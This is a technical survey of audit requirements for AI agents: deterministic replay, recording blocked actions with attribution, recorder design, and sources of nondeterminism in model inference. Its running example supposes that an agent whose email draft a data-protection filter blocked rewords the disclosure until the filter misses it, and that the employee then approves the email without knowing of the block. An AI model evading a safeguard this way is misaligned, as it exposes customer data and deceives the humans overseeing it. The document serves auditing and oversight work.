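# Deterministic replay and attributable records of blocked actions as audit requirements for AI systems

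## What replay and attributed blocking mean in an AI audit

An audit of an AI system examines what the system did and whether it followed the rules that applied to it. An agent is a program in which a language model reads data, operates other software and acts on somebody's behalf. Agents are harder to audit because their mistakes have effects outside the conversation. An auditor may require deterministic replay, which means that someone can run a recorded execution again and get the same result. The auditor may also require an attributable record of blocked actions, which means that whenever a safeguard stops the agent, the log includes both what the agent tried to do and what stopped it.

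*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a case much like the following to explain what an auditor needs. A company's agent looks up some customer records and drafts an email to a customer. A policy check, software that compares outgoing mail with the company's rules on personal data, blocks the draft. The agent rewrites it, an employee approves the new version, and the email goes out. The next day the recipient complains that the email disclosed information it should not have.

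Suppose the company's log holds only the email that was sent. The agent may have written a single draft that passed the check and was approved by the employee. Or the check may have blocked an earlier draft because of the disclosure, after which the agent reworded the passage until the check no longer detected it, and the employee approved the result without knowing about the block. The sent text could be identical in both cases. Even a log entry showing the block would not be enough to establish evasion, because the agent might have properly removed an account number or merely spelled it out in words to get past the check. The auditor has to see the blocked draft next to the sent one and know which rule the blocked draft broke.

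Practising auditors have begun to make the same distinction. *The AI Audit Trail*, an article from ISACA, the professional association of IT auditors, lists questions that a transcript leaves open: whether a policy check ran, whether a safeguard blocked or filtered the response, and whether anything bypassed the controls. In the article's terms, an organisation that cannot answer them has a record of the event but not of the control path.

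### The working vocabulary

An agent runs in a loop. The surrounding program gives the model a task. The model proposes a step, the program carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the task ends. A step that uses other software, such as a database query or a send-email command, is a tool call. The trajectory is the ordered sequence of model outputs, tool calls and tool results in one run. In the email example, it includes the record lookup, both drafts, both attempts to send and the refusal after the first attempt.

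A gate is any component that can allow, block, change or defer an output or action before it takes effect. The policy check is a gate, and so is the approval step. When a gate, a person or the model itself stops something that a user requested or the agent proposed, the logged fact of this is a suppression event. Attribution means identifying the component, rule, version and person responsible for that event. An entry reading "blocked by policy" has almost none. An entry that gives the mail filter's version, the rule on account numbers and the owner of that rule has a good deal more. (Nian and colleagues use "responsibility attribution" more widely, for the whole chain from user through agent and tool to outside service behind any action, including actions that went ahead.)

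People can also act as gates, and their decisions need their own records. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of agents, says the record of a human decision should include who approved, with what authority, what information they had, what they decided and when, and any changes they made. In the email case, the information matters most, because approving the polished second draft without knowing about the block is a different decision from approving it with that knowledge.

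An audit log serves a different purpose from a debugging log. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes audit records as evidence for adjudication. Their structure is fixed by contract, and the architecture guarantees that they are complete without relying on developers' diligence. Tampering can be detected, and investigators can use the records long afterwards with only partial access to the system.

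Mudasiru (2026) observes in *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* that existing monitoring platforms capture execution logs but cannot reproduce a run in isolation. Deterministic replay means running a recorded execution again so that the same recorded inputs produce the same states and outputs. It comes in two forms.

In playback, the replay software returns the recorded model and tool responses instead of generating new ones. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes one such system, which stores each model response under a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the full request, and returns that response whenever the same request comes up during replay. An auditor who plays back the email run sees the same first draft, block and second draft, and no new email goes out.

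In re-execution, the model, the tools or both run again. *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on an open-source recorder for agent runs, defines an "exact" mode that uses the same model weights, software container, data and environment as the original. The output bytes match if the original run was deterministic. Otherwise the re-execution may diverge, so a match has to be checked. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that if the tools also run live, a difference between the runs may come from the agent or from changed tool responses. For example, if the customer's record has changed since the complaint, the agent may write a different email for that reason alone.

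The two forms can also be combined. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) takes some responses from the record and runs the remaining parts live with new code. In the email example, this would mean running a revised policy check on the recorded first draft to see whether the revised check still blocks the draft.

Papers use "replay" inconsistently, which can mislead an auditor reading a vendor's claim. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses the word for rerunning or re-evaluating a single decision on its recorded inputs. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), a study of agents trained by trial and error, lists inconsistent use of "replay" among the failures of its first prototype. It also distinguishes a faithful trace from an explanation. A full trace of one training run on CartPole, a toy task of balancing a pole, held about 97,646 transitions, too many for a person to inspect.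 It also contained no information about situations the agent never met. Similarly, a perfect replay of the email run reproduces the second draft but does not show whether the agent would have evaded a different rule.

In a safety case, a company sets out its reasons for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use, together with the evidence for them. If the company claims in its safety case that the mail filter stops disclosures of customer data, suppression events are part of the evidence, and a reviewer can use replay to test the claim.

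### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is the work of reconstructing behaviour from that evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. Good auditing does not make up for missing auditability, so the company in the example could hire excellent auditors and still learn nothing about the email.

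The result of a defensible audit can be written as a verdict with five parts, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action under audit, c is the context in which it happened, ν is the finding that it complied with or violated a stated policy, r is the responsible component or chain of components, and σ is the guarantee protecting the record from alteration. Each part needs its own kind of evidence. If an email was blocked, then approved and sent, a log with only the sent email supplies s but omits the block and the approval, which belong to c. Without them, the auditor cannot reach a sound ν or r.

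The policy finding can also be undecidable. Suppose the company's rule is that an employee must approve the final text of any email containing customer data. If the log shows an approval but not which draft the employee approved, the auditor cannot decide whether the agent complied, however many other events the log contains. Nian and colleagues prove that when a policy depends on a field that is absent from every relevant record, the records cannot establish whether the policy was followed. They concede that the result is not deep, but it means that whoever designs the log determines, before any incident, which questions an auditor can answer later.

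An auditor who finds no block in the log also cannot tell whether no block happened or nobody recorded it. The paper's measure of how much of a run the log covers cannot separate these cases, and the paper leaves this as an open measurement problem.

Nian and colleagues argue that "a blocked action still needs an explanation", in reply to the objection that stopping harmful actions matters more than explaining them afterwards. They accept that blocking matters a great deal. *DEMM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of governance evidence for agents, supports their argument by noting that permission rules that intercept an agent's actions, even when they work perfectly, do not by themselves let an auditor reconstruct the approval, the acting identity or the policy in force at the time.

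Recording blocks as they happen seems to add little delay. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, their own firewall between an agent and its tools. It answers each tool call with allow, block or pending (a person must decide) and logs each outcome as a distinct state. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 consecutive calls. It recorded the immediate executor of an action but not the full chain of delegation behind it. Nian and colleagues have not yet carried out a complete audit of a single deployed system, so the evidence that such audits are feasible is stronger than the evidence that they work in practice.

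### Where the two ideas come from

Replay began as a way to catch bugs that are hard to reproduce. In *Replay Debugging of Complex Real-Time Systems*, Sundmark, Thane and colleagues (2003) already used the term "deterministic replay" for debugging software that runs many tasks at once. They tried the method on an industrial robot controller and, in a smaller study, on a military aircraft radar.

*Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes the principle of deterministic replay as used in rr, a debugging tool that started at Mozilla. The engineer draws a boundary around a computation. The tool records every input that crosses the boundary and every source of nondeterminism inside it (anything that could turn out differently on a second run), then reruns the computation with the recorded values. This works because processors are mostly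 deterministic. In rr, the boundary lies between a program and the operating system's kernel, so the program's own instructions run again while the kernel's responses come from the recording. During replay, rr reproduces the effects of opening files without reopening them.

Agent replay moves the boundary to the model call. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) re-executes the ordinary code around the model but records the model's output, because it treats the model call as the one nondeterministic input that engineering can't remove. The flight recorder is a looser precedent, since it preserves data without re-running anything. Course notes from the University of Washington list flight recorders among approaches to record and replay, and auditing among the applications. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a later technical report on the recorder described above, calls that software a "black-box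 recorder" for agents. The report also gives a good reason for wanting one, which is that model providers change their systems without notice, so running an agent again months later is a new experiment rather than a reproduction of the old one.

The idea of a suppression event comes from the theory of runtime enforcement, which studies monitors that keep a running program within a policy. Earlier monitors could only halt the program. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) analysed monitors that can also suppress a single forbidden action and let the program continue. In that model, an outside observer sees only the actions that the monitor lets through. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2018) likewise turns a suppressed action into a silent one. An auditor who wants a record of blocked actions therefore needs information that an observer cannot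 see in either model.

### One without the other

Replay helps an auditor determine how an outcome came about. Attributed suppression events record each blocked action and what blocked it. A system can provide either one alone.

The debugger rr (O'Callahan et al.) provides replay without attribution. Linux programs can install a filter, seccomp-bpf, that inspects each request to the kernel and may deny it. The debugger records the filter's effects and replays them faithfully by observing the kernel, without interpreting the filter's rules. A request denied in the original run is denied again in the replay, but the replay does not by itself identify the rule that caused the denial. With this kind of replay, an auditor could repeatedly watch the company's first email fail to send and still not know why.

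Attribution without replay is at least as easy to find. *Brain API* (2026) examines admission control, in which a checker admits or rejects one proposed object at a time and writes a log entry. Gatekeeper, a widely used checker of this kind, explains its rejections, but nobody can re-derive a decision from the log entry alone. The paper poses six questions an auditor might ask and finds that an auditor could answer two of them from the log and all six from the paper's own record format. This score calls for some caution because the designers of that format chose the questions, and two of the six concern alternatives that an admission checker never receives. The problem of re-deriving decisions does not depend on the score.

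Some research designs partly combine replay and attributed blocking. *Faramesh* (2026) stores each authorisation decision with enough information to evaluate it again. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) argues that the same log, action and rule versions always yield the same intervention, assuming that every relevant action passes through the control layer. Both designs make only the gate's decision repeatable. In the email example, an auditor could confirm that the filter would block the first draft again under the same rules, but would not learn why the agent wrote it.

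Standards and guidance mostly address either replay or attributed blocking. In a companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) find that regulators are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions. Their guidance on auditability calls for developers to log the plans an agent rejected, but it does not require them to replay a run or attribute a block. In *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, Kamimura (2026) proposes a common set of claims for recording an AI system's refusals. This proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the body that develops internet standards.

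A limited search found no standard that requires both deterministic replay and attributable records of blocked actions together, though one may exist. The closest match is a specification self-published by AIEP Hub, which is not a standards body. In it, AIEP Hub lists a suppression record containing the violated rule and promises deterministic replay of any output from stored log entries.

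## Recording an agent's run so that it can be replayed

An auditor can replay a run only if the recorder saved everything that influenced the run. To identify those influences, it helps to treat the agent as a state machine, a system that is always in exactly one state and moves to the next when an event occurs. In the email example, the state includes the conversation so far, the current draft and the program's current step. The events are inputs from outside the program, such as the task, a response from the model or a customer record from the database.

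If f is the program's rule for getting from one state to the next, a run follows the equation

sₖ = f(sₖ₋₁, eₖ)

where eₖ is event number k and sₖ is the state after it. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, write a deterministic processing step in nearly the same way. They note that the equation fails when a language model does the processing, because a model can answer the same prompt differently even under settings meant to prevent this. Recorders get around the problem by treating the model's response as one more event, so that f covers only the ordinary code around the model.

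Quessadda-Vial (2026), in *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)*, proves that a replay then has only one possible outcome, given four assumptions: the starting state is fixed, the events are the same, they come in the same order, and f is deterministic, meaning that it always returns the same result for the same state and event. The proof is by induction. Before the first event, the original run and the replay are both in the starting state s₀. If they are in the same state after k events, both apply f to that state and the same next event, so their states also match after k + 1 events. They therefore agree after every event, including the last.

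Quessadda-Vial applies the argument to a graph of the components involved in a run. The replay rebuilds this graph from the log without running the agent. The proof uses no special property of the graph, so it also holds for an agent's own code.

The assumptions are hard to meet. *Proof of Execution* (2026), which proves a similar theorem, also requires that f have no hidden inputs. It sorts a run's dependencies into three classes: deterministic ones, which replay can recompute; those that were saved, such as a file or a web page, whose copies replay can use; and nondeterministic ones that nobody captured, which replay cannot cover.

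### Why a second run differs

The table lists common reasons why a second run differs from the first, the assumption each one breaks, and what the recorder must keep to restore that assumption.

| What differs the second time | Assumption broken | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| The company has changed the prompt, model, tools or policies | Fixed start | The version of each, and the original prompt |
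| The customer database has changed before the run begins | Fixed start | A copy of the starting data, or every result read from it |
| The model words its answer differently | Same events | The full request and the full response |
| A tool returns new data, an error or nothing at all | Same events | The arguments and the result, including errors and timeouts |
| A call that failed before now succeeds, so the program does not retry | Same events | Every attempt as a separate event |
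| A search finds different documents | Same events | The text of the documents it returned |
| Two tool calls run at once and finish in the opposite order | Same order | The order in which results reached the program |
| The code reads the clock or draws a random number | Deterministic f | Each value it obtained, or the state of the random generator |
| A developer has changed the agent's code | Deterministic f, since f is now a different function | The exact code version |

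Clock readings and random numbers are easy to miss when recording a run because they look like part of the program. *The Log is the Agent* describes ActiveGraph, a system that forbids an agent's code from obtaining the time, random numbers or new identifiers directly. The code instead takes the time from the recorded event and gets identifiers from a deterministic generator. ActiveGraph detects violations only during a strict replay, which reruns the code and stops at the first event that differs from the log. *Deterministic Replay* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that the time can also enter through the prompt, where a timestamp will be later on the second run.

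*PACE* (2026), a paper on restricting what agents can do with tools, gives a practical list of versions to record. Its manifest includes the code commit, a fingerprint of the software container, the model revision, a hash of the policy configuration and the random seed. A policy hash would let the auditor of the email run confirm which rules the mail filter applied, if the company also kept the rules. *Replayable Financial Agents* recommends recording both the model settings that the experimenter requested and those that the program sent to the provider, and warns that a seed does not guarantee repetition.

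When several agents work together, the record of a run needs to include the order of events as well as which events depended on which. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, store the order separately from the dependency graph because the same graph may allow several valid orders.

### State that the log misses

Recording a random seed once, at the start of a run, may not be enough to reproduce the run. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, studied 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a test environment of simulated apps such as Spotify and Gmail. They reran the agents' recorded code without calling a model. Setting the seed once reproduced the printed output, database changes and test verdict in 42 of the 71 runs, compared with 68 when they reset the seed before every interaction.

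Most of that gap was superficial. Of the 29 runs that failed with a single seed, 25 first diverged in text about when a login token expired. When Liu and Lu let the code continue past that point, 24 of the 25 ended with the same database changes and verdict as the recording, and the other did not finish. The remaining four runs are more worrying for an auditor because they printed the right text and received the right verdict but left different data in the phone app, including different password-reset codes.

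A replay can pass all three checks and still be in a different state. One run had 65 interactions, 20 logins and 1,365 requests to the simulated apps, and it passed under both ways of seeding. Liu and Lu then added a few lines of code that logged out of the current session and tried to reuse the first login token. With a single seed, the 20 logins had produced 20 different tokens, so the first one still worked and the code could add a playlist. With repeated seeding, every login had produced the same token, so logging out cancelled it and the app refused access. The environment kept its list of cancelled tokens in memory, so comparing the databases could not reveal this difference.

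The study covers only failed runs in one old version of one environment, so its percentages may not carry over to other systems, but its lesson for a recorder does. A match on output and stored data is good evidence about the part of the run that has already happened, but weaker evidence that someone can safely continue from that point.

### Playing back the blocked email

Suppose that the company recorded the first part of the email run as five events, and that its mail filter is ordinary deterministic code inside the agent program.

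| Event | What the log holds | What happens during playback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The task, with the versions of the code, prompt, model and filter | The program starts from the same configuration |
| 2 | A request to the model, and a response asking for the customer's record | The program builds the request again, and the replay software finds it in the log and returns the stored response |
| 3 | A database query and the record it returned | The replay software returns the stored record without contacting the database |
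| 4 | A second request to the model, and a response containing the first draft and a command to send it | The replay software again matches the request and returns the stored draft |
| 5 | The filter's refusal, with the rule on account numbers | The filter checks the draft again, and the replay software compares its decision with the log |

Bernstein's *Deterministic LLM replay (hermetic by default)*, the documentation of a tool that coordinates AI agents, describes matching each request to a stored response using a key computed from the model, prompt, provider, temperature (a setting that controls randomness) and maximum response length. A response recorded at temperature 0.7 therefore does not match a request at temperature 0, even if the prompt is identical. If the agent made the same request twice and got two different answers, the tool returns them in their original order during replay.

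Chawla and Koul's tool matches calls to recorded responses by counting the calls to each component. The third call to a component gets the third recorded response, and the tool raises an error if there are more or fewer calls than in the recorded run. It does not detect that two calls have swapped places if the totals stay the same. Luan and colleagues detect such swaps by checking both the position and the content of each call.

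Suppose a developer has since added today's date to the prompt, so that at event 2 the program builds a request that is not in the log. By default, Bernstein aborts the run without calling the model. The recorder built by Seyedkazemi Ardebili also stops at any divergence when it serves stored responses, and it returns an error code so that other software can detect the failure. A replay tool can instead call the live model and continue. Bernstein does this only if the user switches it on, and it logs a warning each time, whereas ActiveGraph does it by default when it loads a run. From the first live response onward, the auditor sees a new run that shares its beginning with the old one.

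Returning the most similar recorded response would be worse than either, because the replay could show a sequence of events that never happened. The roadmap of agrepl, a replay tool, includes "fuzzy/AI-based request matching". This matching may be convenient for debugging, but an auditor should ask whether it was switched off.

When a replay diverges from the recorded run, stopping is usually the right behaviour for an audit, and the point of divergence is useful to know. The tool Bernstein finds it by computing a chain of hashes over each run's events, excluding timings. Two runs with the same events therefore end with the same hash even if they took place at different times. If the runs differ, Bernstein reports the first step where they do.

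A missing response also limits what an auditor can learn from playback. An auditor might want to know what the agent would have done next if the filter had let the first draft through. *RagHarnessDebugger* (2026) accepts a replayed comparison only if the recorded outputs cover everything the alternative depends on. The model was never told that its first draft had been sent, so the log does not contain its response to that, and playback cannot supply it.

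### Where tools place the recorder

Mudasiru's paper on deterministic replay describes agrepl, a tool that routes all of an agent's network traffic through a proxy, a program between the agent and outside services that saves each exchange. During replay, the agent runs in an isolated environment with no outbound network access, and the proxy answers from the saved exchanges. The tool also separates meaningful differences between runs from noise in web traffic headers. Across 250 replays on five workloads, Mudasiru reports a fidelity of 1.0, the highest possible, and a 98.3% reduction in the median time per step. The speed-up is expected, since a saved response replaces a call to a model or website.

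agrepl runs the agent's original command again during replay, so its own page's description of replay as "a lookup, not a re-execution" is true only of the model and the outside services. Recording at the network works with programs in any language and requires no changes to their code, but it misses clock readings and random numbers inside the program because they never cross the network. agentrr, which is still a pre-release, records both, along with model and tool calls.

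Other tools record inside the program. Chawla and Koul have developers mark each function that calls a model, calls a tool or chooses the next step. If a developer forgets to mark one, it runs live during replay and no check catches it. Their tool also cannot yet record tool calls that run in parallel. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* describes a simpler approach for software tests, which saves model responses in a file called a cassette. Docker suggests trying a hundred versions of an agent's configuration against one cassette to save money. This is reasonable for testing the surrounding code, but it doesn't test how the model would respond to the new configurations, because the saved responses were generated without them. Docker advises making a new recording when an agent's instructions change significantly.

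If Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder fails during a run, by default it logs the error and lets the agent continue, so that the fault doesn't interrupt the company's work. This is sensible for most businesses, but it makes auditing harder because the gap may go unnoticed for months, until a replay stops at a missing response. A company that promises auditors a replayable record of every run would need to stop the agent when recording fails, or at least mark the run as incomplete.

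Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, change how the agent works so that replay becomes part of normal operation. They divide a job into steps that each produce a saved document, and they declare in advance which documents each step may read. Every step v has an identity

kᵥ = h(σᵥ, xᵥ, {kᵤ})

where h is a hash function, σᵥ is the specification of the step, xᵥ is the hash of its inputs, and the kᵤ are the identities of the steps immediately before it. If the identity has not changed, the system reuses the saved document. If it has changed, the system runs that step again, along with the steps that depend on it.

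One experiment compared a graph-based system with two versions of an ordinary agent on a policy memo about expanding telehealth, with three runs per condition. In the first task, the systems received new information about staff recruitment that was irrelevant to the memo. The graph-based system left every byte of the memo unchanged in all three runs and used 382 input tokens (word fragments that models read). Both ordinary agents rewrote the memo every time, using about 11,700 tokens, and usually added recruitment material. In the second task, an edit to the memo's criteria had to carry through to later documents. All three systems updated the memo correctly, but only the graph-based one kept the other documents consistent with it. It was also the slowest, taking 73.6 seconds, while the ordinary agents took 38.7 and 31.1.

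The comparison somewhat favours the graph system, because only that system received a map of the dependencies. Rosen and Rosen also tested document maintenance rather than incident auditing. An auditor could still use the identities to see why the system reused a document or produced a new one. However, the identities reflect only declared inputs, so a step that read the clock without declaring it would keep the same identity even when its output changed.

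### What a successful playback proves

If the email run replays without a mismatch, the auditor knows that the surrounding code, given the recorded responses, behaves as logged. The auditor can then, for example, step through the code that prepared the approval screen and see whether the screen showed the employee the earlier block or only the second draft.

The model never runs during playback, so playback does not show that it would write the same drafts again. Seyedkazemi Ardebili claims determinism only for the mode that serves stored responses. *PACE* reports a run with fresh model calls separately, as a "non-deterministic replication". Mudasiru's perfect fidelity score is evidence only that the tool returns what it saved. Chawla and Koul found no divergence in 20 repetitions of their test suite, but they used simulated models. They state that the result validates the replay mechanism,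 not reproduction with a live provider.

Replaying the recorded start of a run does not guarantee that the run will end the same way. Luan and colleagues took 536 failed runs by teams of agents, replayed each one up to a chosen point and let the models continue live from there. The same failure recurred in 80.78% of executions, compared with 67.97% when they ran the whole task again. Replaying the history helps an investigator who wants to study a failure, but about a fifth of the attempts still did not reproduce it.

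Playback also cannot test a component whose answers come from the log. Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the code of tools that refuse unsafe actions. A test that took every tool result from the record detected none of them, since the altered code never ran. When they ran the tools live on the recorded inputs, they detected 51 of the 82 changes that affected behaviour on those inputs. The other 31 altered only details such as a status label, and the tool still blocked the action. An auditor should therefore ask which components ran during a replay and which were replaced with recordings, because a refusal taken from the log is no evidence that the mail filter works.

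Successful replay also does not prove that a log is true. *Proof of Execution* describes replay fidelity as internal consistency under the recorded context, not agreement with the outside world at the time of the replay. A forger who invents a consistent set of responses could therefore produce a log that replays perfectly. Executing the recorded actions again can expose some forgeries. *reproducible agent trajectory*, a web essay about coding agents, compares this to checking that a published program was built from its published source code. If an agent's recorded edits and commands do not produce the change it submitted, the log cannot be a full account of its work. This check suits software projects, where anyone can start again from the same files, but it is harder to apply to an email that has already been sent.

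### When the provider changes the context

A recorder on the company's side stores the prompt the program sent, but the provider may alter that prompt before it reaches the model. For example, automatic compaction replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a shorter version so that the conversation fits within the model's context limit.

In the email example, compaction between the two drafts could remove the notice that the filter had blocked the first one. The log would still contain the notice as part of the request. An auditor might conclude that the model deliberately evaded the block, even though the model never received the notice. Playback would not reveal the mistake, because the stored request and response would match.

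When Bernstein starts an agent for a run that is meant to be deterministic, it requests that automatic compaction be turned off. If compaction happens anyway, the tool logs it, and a later verification of the run fails. In ordinary runs, the tool permits compaction but writes an entry before the run continues. The entry gives the type of change, the step at which it happened, and fingerprints of what the provider reported about the context before and after. Removing the entry later would break the chain of hashes at that point.

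These fingerprints cover only the provider's description of the change, since the company cannot see the altered context. The auditor can therefore learn that the model's context changed at step 40, for example, but not what the model read from then on. Some of the connections between Bernstein and model providers cannot detect compaction at all, and the tool labels these "declared-blind" in the log. The label lets an auditor distinguish a run without compaction from one in which compaction would have gone undetected.

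None of this helps if a provider changes a context without reporting it. A company that needs to be certain would have to run the model itself or get a record from the provider of what the model actually received.

### How much storage a run needs

The published figures suggest that recordings take little storage, though the estimate depends heavily on how the recorder handles repeated text. Chawla and Koul measured at most 1.44 KB for each recorded call. *The Log is the Agent* reports a sample run with 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. At 1.44 KB each, those 151 calls would take about 0.2 MB. The long run that Liu and Lu examined had 1,365 app requests, which would take about 2 MB at the same size per request.

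These figures are probably too low for serious work, because Chawla and Koul's agents were very small. One of the ordinary agents that Rosen and Rosen tested used 11,655 input tokens to update a memo once. At roughly four bytes of text per token, that is 47 KB, and 103 requests of that size would take up 4.8 MB.

Long runs take more storage to record because an agent typically resends the whole conversation with every request. Suppose each of 200 model calls adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation. The first request contains 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000, and the last 200,000, for a total of 20.1 million tokens, or about 80 MB. If the recorder stores each piece of text only once, the same run needs 200,000 tokens, or about 0.8 MB, plus a small index. Doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the storage needed if the recorder saves every request in full, but only doubles it if the recorder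 saves each piece of text once.

SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology* shows one way to recognise the repeated text. It describes a benchmark built from 393 recorded sessions with a coding agent. The recorder divides each prompt into blocks of 64 tokens and gives every block a hash that also depends on the blocks before it, so prompts that begin with the same text share their first hashes. SemiAnalysis publishes these hashes without the prompts, source code or tool results, which protects the participants. The hashes are enough to recreate the load on a server, but not to replay an agent's decisions. A recorder for audits could use the same hashes and also keep one copy of the text for each hash.

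Recording adds little delay. Chawla and Koul measured a median of 23 microseconds per call when they recorded to memory, which is negligible next to a model call that takes a few seconds. Bernstein lets an operator limit how many past runs stay on disk and deletes the oldest ones first, so a company that expects an auditor to ask about an email months later has to set the limit high enough to keep the relevant run until then.

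## Why the same prompt gives different text, and what exact repetition costs

Playback doesn't show whether the model would write the same second draft again. Testing that requires running the model on the recorded prompt, and the new text may differ from the old for three unrelated reasons. The software may be configured to pick words partly at random, the arithmetic behind the choice may come out slightly differently, or the provider may have withdrawn the model, so that the auditor is testing a different one. Reusing a recorded seed repeats the random choices, and engineers can remove the numerical differences, but neither helps if the original model is no longer available.

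### From scores to words

A language model produces text one token at a time. For each position it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software converts the scores into probabilities with the formula

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature. Suppose that at some point in the customer email only two tokens have a realistic chance, and that their scores are 5 and 4. At temperature 1 their probabilities are 73% and 27%. At temperature 0.5 they are 88% and 12%, and as T approaches zero the first token's probability approaches 100%. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so software treats that setting as an instruction to take the highest-scoring token every time.

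At any higher temperature, the software uses a pseudo-random number to pick each token. It calculates these numbers from a starting value, the seed, so the same seed always gives the same series. In the example at temperature 1, the software might take the first token if the number is below 0.7311 and the second token otherwise. This randomness is deliberate, and anyone with the seed can reproduce it.

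LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* explains how SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, handles seeds on a shared server. The usual sampling function in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, can give a request different random draws depending on which other requests the server is processing. SGLang instead uses the request's own seed to calculate random noise for each candidate token, adds the noise to the token's score, and picks the token with the highest total. According to SGLang's current documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, a request without a seed gets the seed 42 in deterministic mode.

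Exact repetition requires the model's scores to repeat, but a seed reproduces only the random draw. If the first token's probability falls from 0.7311 to 0.7309, a draw of 0.7310 selects the second token instead of the first. Temperature zero involves no draw, but a tiny change can still reverse the order of two nearly equal scores.

### Why the scores shift

Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, illustrates the consequence in a post from September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, where 1e20 stands for 1 followed by twenty zeros:

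(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, the sum in brackets needs 22 digits. The format keeps about 16, so the 0.1 is lost and the subtraction gives 0. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the result is 0.1. The post also adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The exact total is zero, but the computer produces 102 different totals, all within about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ of zero. Language models often use shorter formats to save time. One of them, BF16, keeps only two or three decimal digits, so its rounding errors are much larger.

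Rounding explains why the order of additions matters, but not why that order changes between runs. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the chip that runs the model, gives identical bits every time. People often attribute the changes to the GPU's many cores, which work at the same time and may finish in any order. Some GPU programs do vary for this reason, but Thinking Machines Lab finds that the computation from prompt to scores normally uses none of them. A server that received the same set of requests would return the same answers.

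In practice, the set of requests changes constantly. A server processes prompts from many users in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. GPU programs divide up the additions differently for different batch sizes, because the fastest method for one row of numbers is not the fastest for two thousand. The post multiplies one row by a matrix, both alone and as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row should be equal, but they differ by up to 1,669. The relative error is small, because the inputs run from −1,000 to 1,000 and the partial sums reach about a billion. Each calculation gives exactly the same result when repeated at the same batch size.

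A busier server processes requests in bigger batches, which changes the order of additions and shifts the token scores slightly. The highest-scoring token usually stays the same, but when two tokens are nearly tied, the shift can swap their ranking. Every later token depends on the text so far, so the two answers then diverge.

Thinking Machines Lab measured how often this happens with Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model that anyone can download. It ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. There were 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the company replaced the GPU programs responsible for the variation, all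 1,000 answers were the same.

The figure of 80 comes from one prompt and one model, so it doesn't carry over to other cases, but the mechanism is general. In the email run, a near-tie could decide whether the first draft included the customer's account number. The filter would block one version and pass the other, and the two runs might differ only in other users' traffic. An auditor who re-executes the run and gets a harmless draft therefore learns very little about the original.

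### Keeping the order of additions fixed

Batch invariance removes this dependence on traffic. If F is a kernel (a program that runs on the GPU) and X is any batch that contains the request xᵢ, the kernel is batch-invariant when

F(X)ᵢ = F(xᵢ)

with equality down to the last bit. The result for a request is then the same whether the request runs alone or in company. Three of a language model's operations add up long lists of numbers, and Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels for all three.

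Normalisation rescales each token's list of numbers by its typical size, which requires adding up their squares. A kernel can give each list to one core, which adds the squares in a fixed order. With a small batch, this leaves most cores idle, so fast kernels split each list among several cores and combine the parts, which changes the order of addition. The simplest fix is to leave the cores idle, since small batches finish quickly anyway.

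Matrix multiplication has the same problem on a larger scale. The kernel cuts the result into tiles and gives each tile to a core. A result of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers contains only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to keep a large GPU busy, so fast kernels also split the sums within each tile. For small batches, they may also switch to hardware instructions that can add in a different order. The batch-invariant version uses one tile size and one instruction for every batch. It runs about 20% slower than cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library.

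Attention is the hardest of the three. It combines information from all the earlier tokens, and the server keeps intermediate results for those tokens in a cache. Suppose the kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If it handles the two sets separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. Without a cache, the same 128 tokens fill exactly four blocks, so the additions are grouped differently. Thinking Machines Lab puts the new tokens into the cache before the kernel runs, so that the layout is always the same.

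Long conversations cause a further difficulty, because the kernel has to divide the earlier tokens among several cores to finish in reasonable time. A fast kernel might divide 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250 one time and a different number of parts the next, depending on how many cores are free. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of each part instead of the number, so it always divides 1,000 tokens into three parts of 256 and one of 232.

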